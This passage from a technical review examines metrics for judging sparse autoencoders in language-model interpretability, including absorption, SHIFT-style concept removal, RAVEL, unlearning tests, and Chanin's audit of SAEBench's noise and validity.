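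SAEBench found the same trends. In Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, absorption became worse as the number of latents rose from 16,000 to a million. Among the designs that Karvonen and colleagues trained themselves, ReLU did worst on absorption and Matryoshka did best. They report that hierarchical designs led the others by 30 to 40% on absorption and spurious correlation removal, far more than on sparse probing. The designs also ranked differently on absorption than on reconstruction. P-anneal SAEs consistently beat Gated SAEs on absorption but did worse on loss recovered.

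Matryoshka SAEs do well because their training works against absorption. They must reconstruct the activations with a small first group of latents, then with larger groups that contain the smaller ones. The first group may have no latent for "short", so the "starts with S" latent has to be active on that word. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders (2025)* compares versions with three, five and ten groups, and the versions with less absorption had worse loss recovered. Ten groups gave slightly less absorption than the usual five but much worse loss recovered and automated interpretability. Three groups improved loss recovered but made absorption worse.

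These results come mostly from Gemma-2-2B. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, Karvonen and colleagues found substantially different patterns for all the metrics that use labelled concepts, including absorption. They suspect that the small model represents things like spelling too weakly. If so, these tests require a model that has learned the concept well, and a poor result on a small model may be due to the model rather than the SAE.

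### What spelling leaves out

Spelling is convenient because a program can read a token's first letter from the vocabulary list. This provides thousands of examples with error-free labels, and no person or language model has to judge them. The hierarchy is also certain, because "short" starts with S in every context. Few other concepts have all these advantages, so the test covers only 26 closely related ones.

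It is unclear how far the results apply to other concepts. The same incentive exists wherever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". However, the first letter depends only on the token, so a latent devoted to that token can easily absorb it. Most properties of text depend on context and have exceptions, and in the artificial data even a 5% exception rate weakened absorption. The rate of absorption might therefore be higher for letters than for most concepts. But an SAE design could do well on letters and still absorb untested concepts. *Tree SAE (2026)*, which proposes a newer hierarchical design, uses the same first-letter task.

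Both versions of the test also depend on the probe being correct. If the probe finds only part of how the model represents a letter, or picks up something merely correlated with that representation, the score will be wrong for every SAE. The original test limits this risk by checking the effect on the model's answer, which SAEBench's version does not do.

Finally, the test detects only missed cases. Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs with a low L0 tend to have first-letter latents that are precise but miss many words, while those with a high L0 catch more words but are also active on wrong ones. Raising L0 can thus reduce absorption by making latents less specific. A latent active on every word would never miss a word starting with S, so the original test could not find any absorption in it. Absorption scores are therefore meaningful only alongside a measure of precision.

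In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) study whether an SAE still works after many of the model's weights are removed to make it cheaper to run. They argue that four groups of SAEBench metrics together cover every relevant way of failing, and they use the absorption test to check whether individual latents still respond correctly. But the test does not measure false alarms, which they count among the relevant failures. It also covers only spelling, so damage to other latents could go unnoticed unless it affected the professions and product categories used in the other metrics.

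### Concepts that nobody has listed

All these tests begin with a concept that a researcher has named. Peng and colleagues argue that this puts SAEs at a disadvantage, because SAEs' strength is finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. The studies where SAEs did badly, such as those on probing, steering and unlearning, started with a given concept, whereas the studies that Peng and colleagues count as successes used SAEs to find concepts. Someone who already knows the concept can collect examples and train a probe, or just ask a language model, but neither method produces a list of candidates when the concept is unknown.

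In one of their examples, Movva and other researchers studied which news headlines attract readers. They trained an SAE on vector representations of the headlines, selected the latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. The resulting hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from methods without an SAE, and raters found them more helpful. Another example is Anthropic's study of how a model writes rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the next line. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, which nobody would have known to train a probe to detect.

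Peng and colleagues discuss two replies. Some researchers think the most important problems, such as steering a model, involve known concepts, so success at discovery would not rescue SAEs. Others think the division is too sharp, because SAEs may yet do well on known concepts. Peng and colleagues accept the second point and cite Arad and colleagues' steering results in its favor. Kantamneni and colleagues' work suggests a third reply, that ordinary probes can also make discoveries. They discovered the punctuation problem in the ChatGPT dataset by looking at SAE latents, which is the kind of discovery Peng and colleagues have in mind. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of the Pile, looked at where it was most active, and found punctuation again. They still see some advantage for SAEs, which can separate several causes where an ordinary probe gives only one.

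The objection does show that a sparse autoencoder could do worse than an ordinary probe on known concepts and still be useful for discovering new ones. But it is a weaker reason to ignore tests on known concepts altogether. If the latent for "starts with S" has unexplained gaps, a latent for an unfamiliar concept may have them too, and nobody will have the labels to detect them. Known concepts may even be easier for an autoencoder to capture, since people tend to list concepts that are common and clear.

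Peng and colleagues reply that an unreliable latent does less harm in discovery. Once researchers have used it to find a candidate concept, they can label the data for that concept directly and test the hypothesis without the latent. This protects against false discoveries but not missed ones. If absorption stops a latent from activating on many of the relevant headlines, its link with engagement will look weaker, and the researchers may never select it.

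Discovery also reintroduces language-model labels. A latent that nobody was looking for has no ready-made label, so in the headline study a language model wrote one. For a large dataset, a language model will often do the later labelling too. If the model mislabels the latent, the researchers may test the wrong hypothesis and reject a concept that does matter.

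## Tests by intervention

A latent can be active on biographies of women without affecting what the model does. Sparse probing would still give it a high score as a gender latent, because a probe uses only the latent's activity. To find out whether anything depends on a latent, researchers have to change it and see what else changes. Intervention also tests whether they have found all the latents that carry a concept. If ten latents carry information about gender, a probe may do well with one of them, but setting that one to zero leaves the other nine in place.

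### A person chooses what to remove

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced SHIFT, a method for removing an unwanted signal from a classifier. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. On a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9% of the time.

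The researchers next looked for the latents that the classifier relied on. Zeroing each one separately would have been slow, so they estimated the effect as

effect of zeroing ≈ −a × g

where a is the latent's activation and g is the rate at which the classifier's error changes with it. They averaged g over ten points between a and zero, because the rate can change along the way. This left 67 latents. For each one, they read the passages that activated it most and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they zeroed it. They judged 55 latents irrelevant to profession and set them to zero. They used no language-model labels and no further labelled biographies.

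The table gives accuracy on the balanced biographies. The last column is the profession accuracy for whichever of the four groups did worst.

| Version of the classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents removed, chosen by reading | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
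| 55 latents removed, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Marks and colleagues intended selection with gender labels as an upper bound. This method used the balanced data to find the 55 latents, out of the same 67, that contributed most to gender accuracy. Average accuracy was the same as when people chose latents by reading, but accuracy for the worst group was 13 points lower. Since the four groups are equal in size, the other three must have averaged about 97%, compared with 93% when people chose. The two sets of 55 share at least 43 latents, so the gap comes from at most 12 differences in selection. A gap in one classifier is weak evidence that reading is generally better, but it shows that two selections with the same average accuracy can differ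 substantially in their accuracy for each group.

### Claude in the person's place

A benchmark cannot ask someone to read dozens of latents for every SAE. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, therefore automated SHIFT. They ranked the latents by an attribution score:

attribution = (d · p)(ā₊ − ā₋)

Here d is the latent's direction, p is the direction the classifier uses, and ā₊ and ā₋ are the latent's average activations on texts with and without the concept. If d · p is 0.5 and the latent averages 4 on women's biographies and 1 on men's, its attribution for gender is 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 1.5. A latent that averages 6 on both has an attribution of zero, however closely its direction matches the classifier's.

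Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged up to 50 of the top latents. It saw the five passages that activated each latent most strongly and the five tokens that the latent most promotes, and rated the latent's relation to each concept from 0 to 4. To check the ratings, the researchers labelled 60 examples themselves and adjusted the prompt where Claude disagreed. They report the final agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

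κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, above the minimum of 0.4 that Karvonen and colleagues had set. If chance agreement were 50%, Claude and the researchers would have agreed on 72% and 79% of the examples. The researchers mention no separate examples for the final check, so agreement may be lower on latents they didn't use to adjust the prompt.

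Claude often gave a 0 to latents related to the concept, so the researchers accepted any latent with a rating of at least 1. Under their rubric, a latent can get a 1 even when none of its passages is directly about the concept and only single tokens are distantly related to it. They acknowledge that this is much less demanding than predicting activations from an explanation. The paper also describes the filter inconsistently. In one passage the filter keeps latents related to a concept, and in another it keeps latents unrelated to the concept the classifier should preserve. A latent for the word "midwife", which suggests both a gender and a profession, could pass the first version of the filter and fail the second.

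### Removing the judge

In the same paper, the researchers also tried a version without Claude. They trained a second probe on the unwanted signal, here gender, and removed the latents with the highest attribution for that probe. SAEBench adopted this version, which needs no language-model judge. Karvonen and colleagues justify the choice partly with ratings from such a judge, which, like human raters, had found the selected latents readable and well matched to the concepts.

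The other evidence is that filtering made little difference to the ranking of SAEs. Scores with and without Claude's filter had a correlation of 0.81 for SHIFT and 0.88 for targeted probe perturbation, a related test. But a filter that rejected nothing would give a correlation of 1, and Claude accepted most of the latents that the gender probe had selected, especially for SAEs with an L0 between 20 and 100. The comparison also covered SAEs of very different quality, which makes a high correlation more likely. A correlation of 0.81 also leaves about a third of the variance in one set of scores unexplained by the other.

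In one case the filter mattered a great deal. Without Claude's filtering, an untrained, randomly initialized SAE did relatively well on targeted probe perturbation. Its L0 was about 9,000, roughly half of its latents, while the model's activations have 2,304 entries. Scores with and without the filter began to agree only once training had made the SAE sparser.

The researchers attribute the untrained SAE's good result to its density, which is a plausible explanation. Among thousands of active random directions, some will point slightly towards any given probe. Removing 50 of these shifts that probe's output in one direction, while the effects on other probes are as likely to be positive as negative and mostly cancel. The SAE can therefore do well on the test even though nobody could say what its latents mean.

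Marks and colleagues planned to run SHIFT on neurons too, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Using gender labels to select the neurons instead still raised profession accuracy from 61.9% to 75.5%. An automatic version of SHIFT therefore gives credit to units that a person could not have used.

Using a gender probe also changes the problem. SHIFT was meant for cases where nobody has data that separates the two signals, or even knows what the unwanted signal is. A person reading the latents might notice an unwanted signal that nobody had expected. The automatic version requires labels for a signal known in advance, and someone with those labels could often train a better classifier directly. It therefore tests only whether an SAE separates two known concepts, which is still useful for comparing SAEs.

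### Spurious correlation removal

SAEBench calls its version of SHIFT spurious correlation removal. The score is the share of the possible improvement that removing the latents achieves:

score = (A_after − A_before) / (A_ceiling − A_before)

A_before and A_after are the biased classifier's accuracies on balanced data before and after the removal, and A_ceiling is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the wanted concept. If accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.75 and the ceiling is 0.95, the score is 0.15/0.35, or 0.43. If removal lowers accuracy to 0.55, the score is −0.14. The same change in accuracy has a larger effect on the score when the classifier starts close to its ceiling, so small errors in accuracy matter more there. If the classifier started at 0.85, a gain of only 0.043 would also score 0.43.

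The test offers some protection against crude removal of latents. On half of the balanced biographies, such as those of female professors, a correct answer about profession is a wrong answer about gender, so the two accuracies can add up to at most 150%. A classifier that gets profession right 91% of the time can match gender on at most 59% of the biographies, so high profession accuracy is possible only if the classifier has lost most of its reliance on gender. Removing latents that carry both signals would also damage the profession signal and limit the score.

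In the 2024 study, the unwanted signal depended on the model. Classifiers on Pythia-70M relied mostly on gender, while those on Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on profession, so for Gemma the researchers removed profession to improve gender detection. For architects and journalists, editing with the best SAE raised gender accuracy from 0.69 to 0.94 and lowered profession accuracy from 0.80 to 0.55. This edit has no practical use, but it is an equally good test of whether an SAE separates the two concepts.

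Better SAEs can make the removal much simpler. Marks and colleagues used SAEs at many places in Pythia-70M. When the 2024 study repeated their task, those SAEs raised profession accuracy from 59% to 88%, and a single TopK SAE in layer 4 raised it to 90%.

SAEBench averages the score over four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories, and its main results remove 20 latents. Most SAE designs did worse as width increased. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of latents removed from 5 to 500, and the decline persisted for most of these designs, which suggests that it didn't arise only because 20 latents are a smaller share of a wider SAE. They suspect that wider SAEs split a concept across more latents or lose parts of it to absorption.

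### Targeted probe perturbation

Spurious correlation removal needs texts with two sets of labels. Targeted probe perturbation needs only one set with several classes, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. The researchers train a probe for each class, remove the latents with the highest attribution for one class, and check what happens to all the probes. Let A_j be the accuracy of the probe for class j, and A_ij its accuracy after they remove the latents for class i. The intended score is

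score = mean of (A_j − A_ij) where i = j, minus mean of (A_j − A_ij) where i ≠ j

The score is the drop in probe accuracy for the intended class minus the average drop for the others. If removing the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy from 0.95 to 0.70 and that of the other probes by an average of 0.02, the dentist score is 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.23. SAEBench prints the formula with A_ij − A_j for both drops, which would give −0.23. This must be a misprint, because the accompanying text treats high scores as good. The formula in the 2024 paper has the same sign and also uses maxima instead of averages.

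SAEs with an L0 above 400 did best on this test, although most researchers use values between 20 and 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that very sparse SAEs have to pack several concepts into each latent. But the untrained SAE also scored well, which suggests that the test partly rewards density itself. Dense SAEs did not have the same advantage on spurious correlation removal, even though that test also removes latents and measures the effect on probes.

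In both tests, the researchers add the SAE's reconstruction error back to the activations after removing the chosen latents. The removal is then the only change to the activations, and the probe can still detect any part of the concept that the SAE failed to capture. An incomplete SAE should therefore score lower.

Neither test shows that the language model uses the latents. The probe reads the SAE's output at the same layer, so removing a latent with activation a subtracts a(d · p) from the probe's total. This doesn't require running the language model again, so the scores take only seconds once the activations are stored. In the original SHIFT, by contrast, many of the SAEs were in earlier layers, so removing their latents changed what later layers computed.

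### RAVEL

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) test whether a method can change one fact in a model's answers about an entity without changing the others. To make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, they replace the activations that represent the country with those from a sentence about Tokyo. The score is the average of cause, which is how often the intended attribute takes the other entity's value, and isolation, which is how often the other attributes keep their own. If the country changes to Japan in 60% of trials, the language stays the same in 90% and the continent in 70%, then cause is 0.60, isolation is 0.80 and the score is 0.70.

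A perfect score on RAVEL may be impossible. A model that places Paris in Japan would be consistent if it also placed Paris in Asia, but RAVEL counts the change of continent as a failure of isolation. All five supervised methods in the study had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. Huang and colleagues treat such failures as information about how the model organizes its knowledge.

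Their own SAE had 16,384 latents for Llama2-7B, and they chose latents for each attribute with a linear classifier. It scored 48.6% on new entities and 46.8% on new sentence templates, while the best supervised method, which trained directly on such replacements, scored 60.1% and 65.6%. Llama2-7B answered the original questions correctly 94 to 97% of the time, so an edit with no effect would have scored about 48%. The SAE's overall result was therefore no better than making no change, although it may have made some successful edits while losing some isolation.

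SAEBench gives SAEs a better chance of scoring well because it selects latents with a mask optimized for a high score. The mask is trained on 7,000 examples, half for cause and half for isolation. A supervised reference method reached 0.87 on this version, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained SAE that Korznikov and colleagues tested on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The two studies' SAE scores are not comparable because the models, SAEs and selection methods all differ.

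Most of the RAVEL data came from existing sources. Huang and colleagues took entities and correct answers from public lists, including the Nobel Prize website, a city time-zone list and US labor statistics. Sentences that merely mention an entity came from Wikipedia. The questions about attributes use short templates, and the paper does not mention using a language model to write them. A program can check most answers against the lists. For open-ended attributes, such as the definition of a verb, the researchers checked by hand that the model's original answers were sensible. SAEBench avoids open-ended attributes by using only cities and Nobel laureates.

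### Unlearning

SAEBench chooses which latents to suppress in its unlearning test by comparing how often each is active on WMDP-bio, a collection of texts about dangerous biology, and on WikiText, which is ordinary Wikipedia text. It discards latents that are active on more than 0.1% or 1% of the WikiText tokens, then takes the 10 or 20 that are most often active on the biology texts. Whenever one of these latents activates, the benchmark replaces its activation with a number between −25 and −200.

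The model then answers multiple-choice questions from WMDP-bio and from the US history, geography, computer science and human aging subjects of MMLU, a general knowledge test. SAEBench uses only questions that the model answered correctly before the intervention, so both accuracies start at 100%. It tries 16 combinations of settings, keeps those with an MMLU accuracy above 99%, and reports the one with the lowest accuracy on dangerous biology. Since the reported setting is the best of 16, the result probably overstates what a setting chosen in advance would achieve.

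A program compares the answers with a key, so the test needs no judge. But the side-effect check covers only subjects far from biology, so suppressing a latent for biology in general could pass it while also removing the model's harmless knowledge of cells or vaccines. An ordinary ReLU SAE cannot produce negative activations, so setting a latent to a negative value pushes the model into states it would not normally reach. A wrong answer might mean that the model has lost the knowledge, or only that the edit disrupts it whenever it reads about biology.

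Scores can depend more on the layer than on the SAE. Google's SAEs, whatever their width, scored close to zero on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, and did better in earlier layers. A low score in those two layers is therefore only weak evidence of the quality of the latents.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that RAVEL and unlearning can succeed with only part of a concept, because changing a few important latents may be enough to alter an answer. Removing a concept from a probe is a stricter test of completeness, since the probe can still detect the concept from any latent that is missed. It complements RAVEL and unlearning, which test the model's behavior.

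### Do more readable SAEs steer better?

An interpretability score could replace an intervention test if readable latents were also the most useful. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tested this with 90 SAEs, covering three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. It took interpretability scores from SAEBench's detection test and steering scores from AxBench, both averaged over 100 latents per SAE. The Kendall rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298, with a 95% range of 0.16 to 0.42.

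The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with an L0 of about 50 but −0.22 among those with an L0 of about 520. The average over groups with matched sparsity was 0.17, with a 95% range that includes zero. Some of the overall correlation may therefore come from sparsity, which can affect both scores and shifts the floor of SAEBench's detection test.

The study then selected latents that were good for steering. It amplified each latent on the prompt "From my experience," and measured the change in

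C = −log(probability of the most likely next token)

If the latent raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.6, C falls by 1.10, from 1.61 to 0.51. The researchers looked for large changes in either direction. The table compares the resulting steering scores with those for Arad and colleagues' output score, which selects latents by how strongly they promote their own top tokens.

| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
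|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in C | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports a 52.52% improvement over the output score, but that figure is the difference in percentage points between two gains over the unselected SAEs. Compared directly, the new scores are 41%, 37% and 13% higher. Some of this improvement may be luck, because the researchers tried several subsets of latents for each SAE, some with only one to five latents, and kept the subset that steered best.

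After selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, not significantly different from zero (p = 0.26). The paper concludes that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective latents. The comparison cannot show this, because the interpretability score was still the average over all 100 latents, while the steering score now came from the selected few. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether those few were unusually easy or hard to interpret.

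Language models also grade both interpretability and steering. An earlier version of *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* names gpt-4o-mini as the steering judge, and SAEBench uses the same model to judge interpretability. Both scores depend on the same written description of each latent. Suppose a latent responds to baseball but its description mentions only statistics. The interpretability judge will predict its activity badly, and the steering judge will look for statistics in a text about baseball. Bad descriptions can therefore lower both scores and create a correlation even if interpretable latents are no better at steering. Unrelated grading errors in the two scores can weaken or hide a real correlation, so the true correlation could be lower or higher than 0.298.

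A study could reduce this problem by computing one of the two measures without a language-model judge. For example, it could compare the interpretability scores with the output score, which is calculated from the studied model's token probabilities. A bad description could then no longer lower both measures at once, although the output score does not measure fluency or relevance to the instruction.

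## Audits of the metrics

A score that uses no language-model judge can still be noisy or measure something other than the quality of an SAE. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin looked for both faults in six SAEBench tests: sparse probing, its later version with 113 datasets, spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation, RAVEL, and automated interpretability, which is the only one that uses a judge. Chanin repeated each test on an unchanged SAE, tracked the scores through training, and compared some of the scores with known features in artificial data.

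### Repeating a test on the same SAE

For the first check, Chanin ran each test five times, with different random seeds, on a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAE stayed the same, so any change in the score was noise. If m is the mean of the five scores and s their standard deviation, then

coefficient of variation = s / m

A small gap between two SAEs' scores may be noise. If each SAE is run once and each score has a standard deviation of s, the gap has a standard deviation of s√2. For 95% confidence, Chanin multiplies this by 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, because five runs give only a rough estimate of s. The smallest reliable difference is therefore about 3.93 s.

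| Test | Mean | s | Coefficient of variation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Probing, one latent, original datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
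| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

A Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents averaged 0.138 on targeted probe perturbation, 0.044 more than the wider one. That gap is about half the smallest reliable difference, so a single run of each could easily put them in the wrong order. By the paper's formula, averaging three runs of each SAE lowers the smallest reliable difference from 3.93 s to about 2.3 s, although the paper's text gives 1.6 s.

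The coefficient of variation exaggerates the contrast between tests. It is about 46 times as high for targeted probe perturbation as for automated interpretability, but the standard deviation is only about five times as high. The rest of the difference comes from dividing by a mean close to zero. The 23% figure also seems to depend on the model, since the same test varied by 7.3% on an SAE for GPT-2 small and by 5.7% on one for Llama-3.1-8B.

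RAVEL's overall score varies less between runs than the two rates it averages. The rate of successful edits and the rate of preserved attributes each had a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, while their average had a standard deviation of 0.001. When one rate rose, the other must have fallen by almost as much.

The judged score was less noisy than several scores that don't use a judge. Because it averages over 1,000 latents, it is much steadier than the rankings of individual latents that van der Ben and colleagues found unstable. Chanin also kept the judge and the rest of the pipeline fixed, so the 0.5% figure excludes the larger shifts that a new judge can cause.

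### A shuffled decoder

A test can be repeatable because part of the SAE has no effect on its score. To check for this, Chanin shuffled the decoder of the Gemma SAE with 16,000 latents, so each latent kept its activations but wrote another latent's direction into the model. A second altered SAE had random weights and a threshold that gave it the same L0 as the original. The scores are averages over three runs of a reduced version of the tests, which used 200 latents for automated interpretability.

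| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling ruins an SAE for reconstruction or steering, but neither automated interpretability nor probing detected it. Both use only the latents' activations, so probing misses the shuffling even though it uses no judge. The three intervention scores fell, and Chanin counts all three as clear passes. However, the fall of 0.042 in targeted probe perturbation could be noise, because the original SAE's score had a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs.

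The gap between the random and trained SAEs gives a better sense of scale than the coefficient of variation. The random SAE scored only 0.096 below the trained one on automated interpretability, so the smallest reliable difference, 0.016, is about a sixth of that gap.

### Scores during training

Chanin next trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, with 50 or 100 active latents per token. Each saw 1.5 billion tokens, and Chanin saved it at 28 points along the way. Reconstruction, probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's overall score improved during training, but the other two intervention scores often fell:

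- Targeted probe perturbation rose for all four SAEs when the test removed 10 latents or fewer, and fell for all four when it removed 50 or more.
- Spurious correlation removal fell for both BatchTopK SAEs at 10 latents, and for all four SAEs at 50 or more.

The steepest fall at 10 latents was 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the period Chanin measured. That drop is large for a test on which the two Gemma Scope SAEs averaged 0.17 and 0.29.

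Chanin treats these declines as proof of a bad metric, because more training should make an SAE better. This is plausible but not certain, because the training loss rewards feature absorption. An SAE might keep improving at reconstruction while its general latents fail to activate on more of the examples they should cover, and its score on a good test of separation between concepts should then fall. The same objection applies to Anthropic's earlier selection of metrics. The declines are more worrying because whether the score rises or falls depends on how many latents the test removes, and nobody has a principled way to choose that number.

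Chanin also used the checkpoints to test whether each metric can distinguish SAEs, dividing the spread between the four SAEs' average scores by the typical fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. This ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, 5.4 to 6.6 for probing with 113 datasets, 4.2 for the original one-latent probing and only 1.8 for automated interpretability. The automated interpretability score had been among the steadiest on a fixed SAE, but it distinguishes SAEs poorly because their average scores differ so little.

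These four SAEs were deliberately different. Researchers more often compare small variations of one design, so Chanin also trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested groups each training step used, with three training runs per version. For each of 34 scores, Chanin estimated how much of the variance came from the version, how much from the training run and how much from the checkpoint. In simulations of pure noise, the version's share exceeded 20% less than once in a thousand trials. Only seven real scores passed that mark:

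- explained variance, mean squared error and the cosine similarity between activations and reconstruction
- the share of latents that are ever active
- probing with 113 datasets, at one and at five latents
- RAVEL's overall score

The first three are nearly the same measurement, so the list contains fewer distinct measurements than entries. Automated interpretability reached 16%, which is weak evidence of a difference. For the original one-latent probing, the version accounted for 5% of the variance and the training run for 71%.

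For nine of the 34 scores, each of the three training runs had a different winner. Random winners would have produced about 13 such cases, since with four versions the chance of three different winners is 38%. A metric that fails to separate the versions is not necessarily insensitive, because the versions may be equally good. Reconstruction error does separate them, but versions that differ in reconstruction need not differ in the quality of their latents. To test whether a metric is insensitive, researchers need SAEs whose quality they already know.

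### Artificial data with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, created such a setting with 16,384 features, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space. For each activation vector x, a program decides which features are active, draws a strength cᵢ for each of them, and adds up their directions dᵢ and a constant vector b:

x = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b

About 34 features are active at a time, and some are active hundreds of times as often as others. 10,880 of the features form 128 trees, which imitate the structure of real concepts. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, just as a golden retriever must be a dog and a dog must be an animal. Features with the same parent can't be active together, just as nothing is both a dog and a bird. The program also makes some features tend to occur together.

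The matching score compares an SAE's directions with the true ones. It pairs each latent with a different feature, choosing the pairs that agree best overall, and averages their similarity:

matching score = (1/M) Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|

Here M is the number of pairs, wⱼ is the unit vector for a latent's direction, and dᵢ is the unit vector for the direction of the feature paired with it. Suppose an SAE has two latents, each with a similarity of 0.9 to "dog" and 0.1 to every other feature. Only one of them can be paired with "dog", so the score is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. Random directions would score about 0.15.

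A second measure, F1, checks whether each latent is active when, and only when, its closest feature is. A latent with exactly the right direction will still have a low F1 if it is also active on many inputs without the feature.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, because they expect real language models to have more features than any SAE has latents. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88, while ordinary probes trained with the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one after another, had the best reconstruction but scored poorly on F1 and on matching the features. When the researchers made the features overlap more, these SAEs reconstructed even better and matched the features even less well. Reconstruction error separates SAEs more sharply than the other scores do, but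 it can rank SAEs higher that match the features less well.

### Which scores track the known features

For the third part of the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and built artificial versions of three tests. A probing task might be to predict whether feature 1,347 is active. Targeted probe perturbation used groups of four features with the same parent in place of professions. Spurious correlation removal used pairs of features from different trees. The table gives rank correlations across the 35 SAEs.

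| Test | Latents used or removed | With matching score | With F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing | 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Probing did reasonably well, but it stops distinguishing between SAEs long before they are perfect. Probes using 16 latents detected single features with over 99% accuracy on nearly every trained SAE, even though the SAEs' matching scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

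Targeted probe perturbation did badly with 10 latents, the usual setting in Chanin's audit, and it also failed a control. An SAE with 4,096 latents should mostly learn the 4,096 most frequent features, so its score on rarer features should be weak evidence of its quality. Yet the correlation with the matching score was higher for the rare features (+0.42) than for the frequent ones (−0.03). The negative correlations with F1 may have arisen because F1 fell steadily as L0 rose in four of the five designs, while earlier results suggested that the test gives denser SAEs higher scores.

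Spurious correlation removal is harder to judge because its correlation depends on the number of latents. With 10 latents the correlation was 0.65. This is statistically indistinguishable from the 0.70 for one-latent probing, since the 95% range with 35 SAEs is roughly 0.4 to 0.8. The correlation stayed positive up to 20 latents, the number used for SAEBench's main results, but was negative at 50.

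The strongest evidence against spurious correlation removal comes from a perfect dictionary. Chanin built an artificial SAE from the first 4,096 true directions and gave it the exact activations of those features, so its matching score and F1 were both 1. With 10 latents removed, this dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal. This may be partly because the test removes a fixed number of latents. A perfect dictionary needs only one latent for a single unwanted feature, so the test would also remove latents for unrelated features. Chanin does not test this explanation.

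Chanin also reports that the correlation for spurious correlation removal changed from +0.90 to −0.10 when the artificial data had different frequencies or strengths, and considers the change too large to be noise. But each figure comes from five trained SAEs and one set of tasks, so a true correlation near 0.4 could produce both by chance. Sparse probing fell to 0.00 on one of the same datasets, which Chanin attributes to an irregular relation between L0 and the matching score. Spurious correlation removal should be judged as leniently as sparse probing here.

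Chanin recommends that researchers stop using spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. The case against both metrics is strong when the tests remove many latents, and the case against targeted probe perturbation is also strong at 10 latents. For spurious correlation removal at 10 or 20 latents, the case rests mainly on the perfect dictionary and on the declines during training.

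Automated interpretability and RAVEL are missing from the table because Chanin could not test them this way. An explainer needs text to read, RAVEL needs a model that answers questions, and the artificial data has neither. Their low noise shows that their scores are repeatable, but doesn't show that they are valid. Chanin's summary still lists automated interpretability and RAVEL's overall score among the metrics to report by default, but leaves their correlation with the known features blank. The audit therefore cannot settle whether judge-free scores are more valid than judged ones. Its most dependable test (probing with 113 datasets) and its two least dependable were all judge-free.

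### Board games

Board games let researchers study trained networks that represent known properties. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024) used two small language models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random games of Othello. The models' input is only lists of moves, but earlier work had found that they represent the position on the board. A program can compute the true position from the moves, so no judge is needed to label it.

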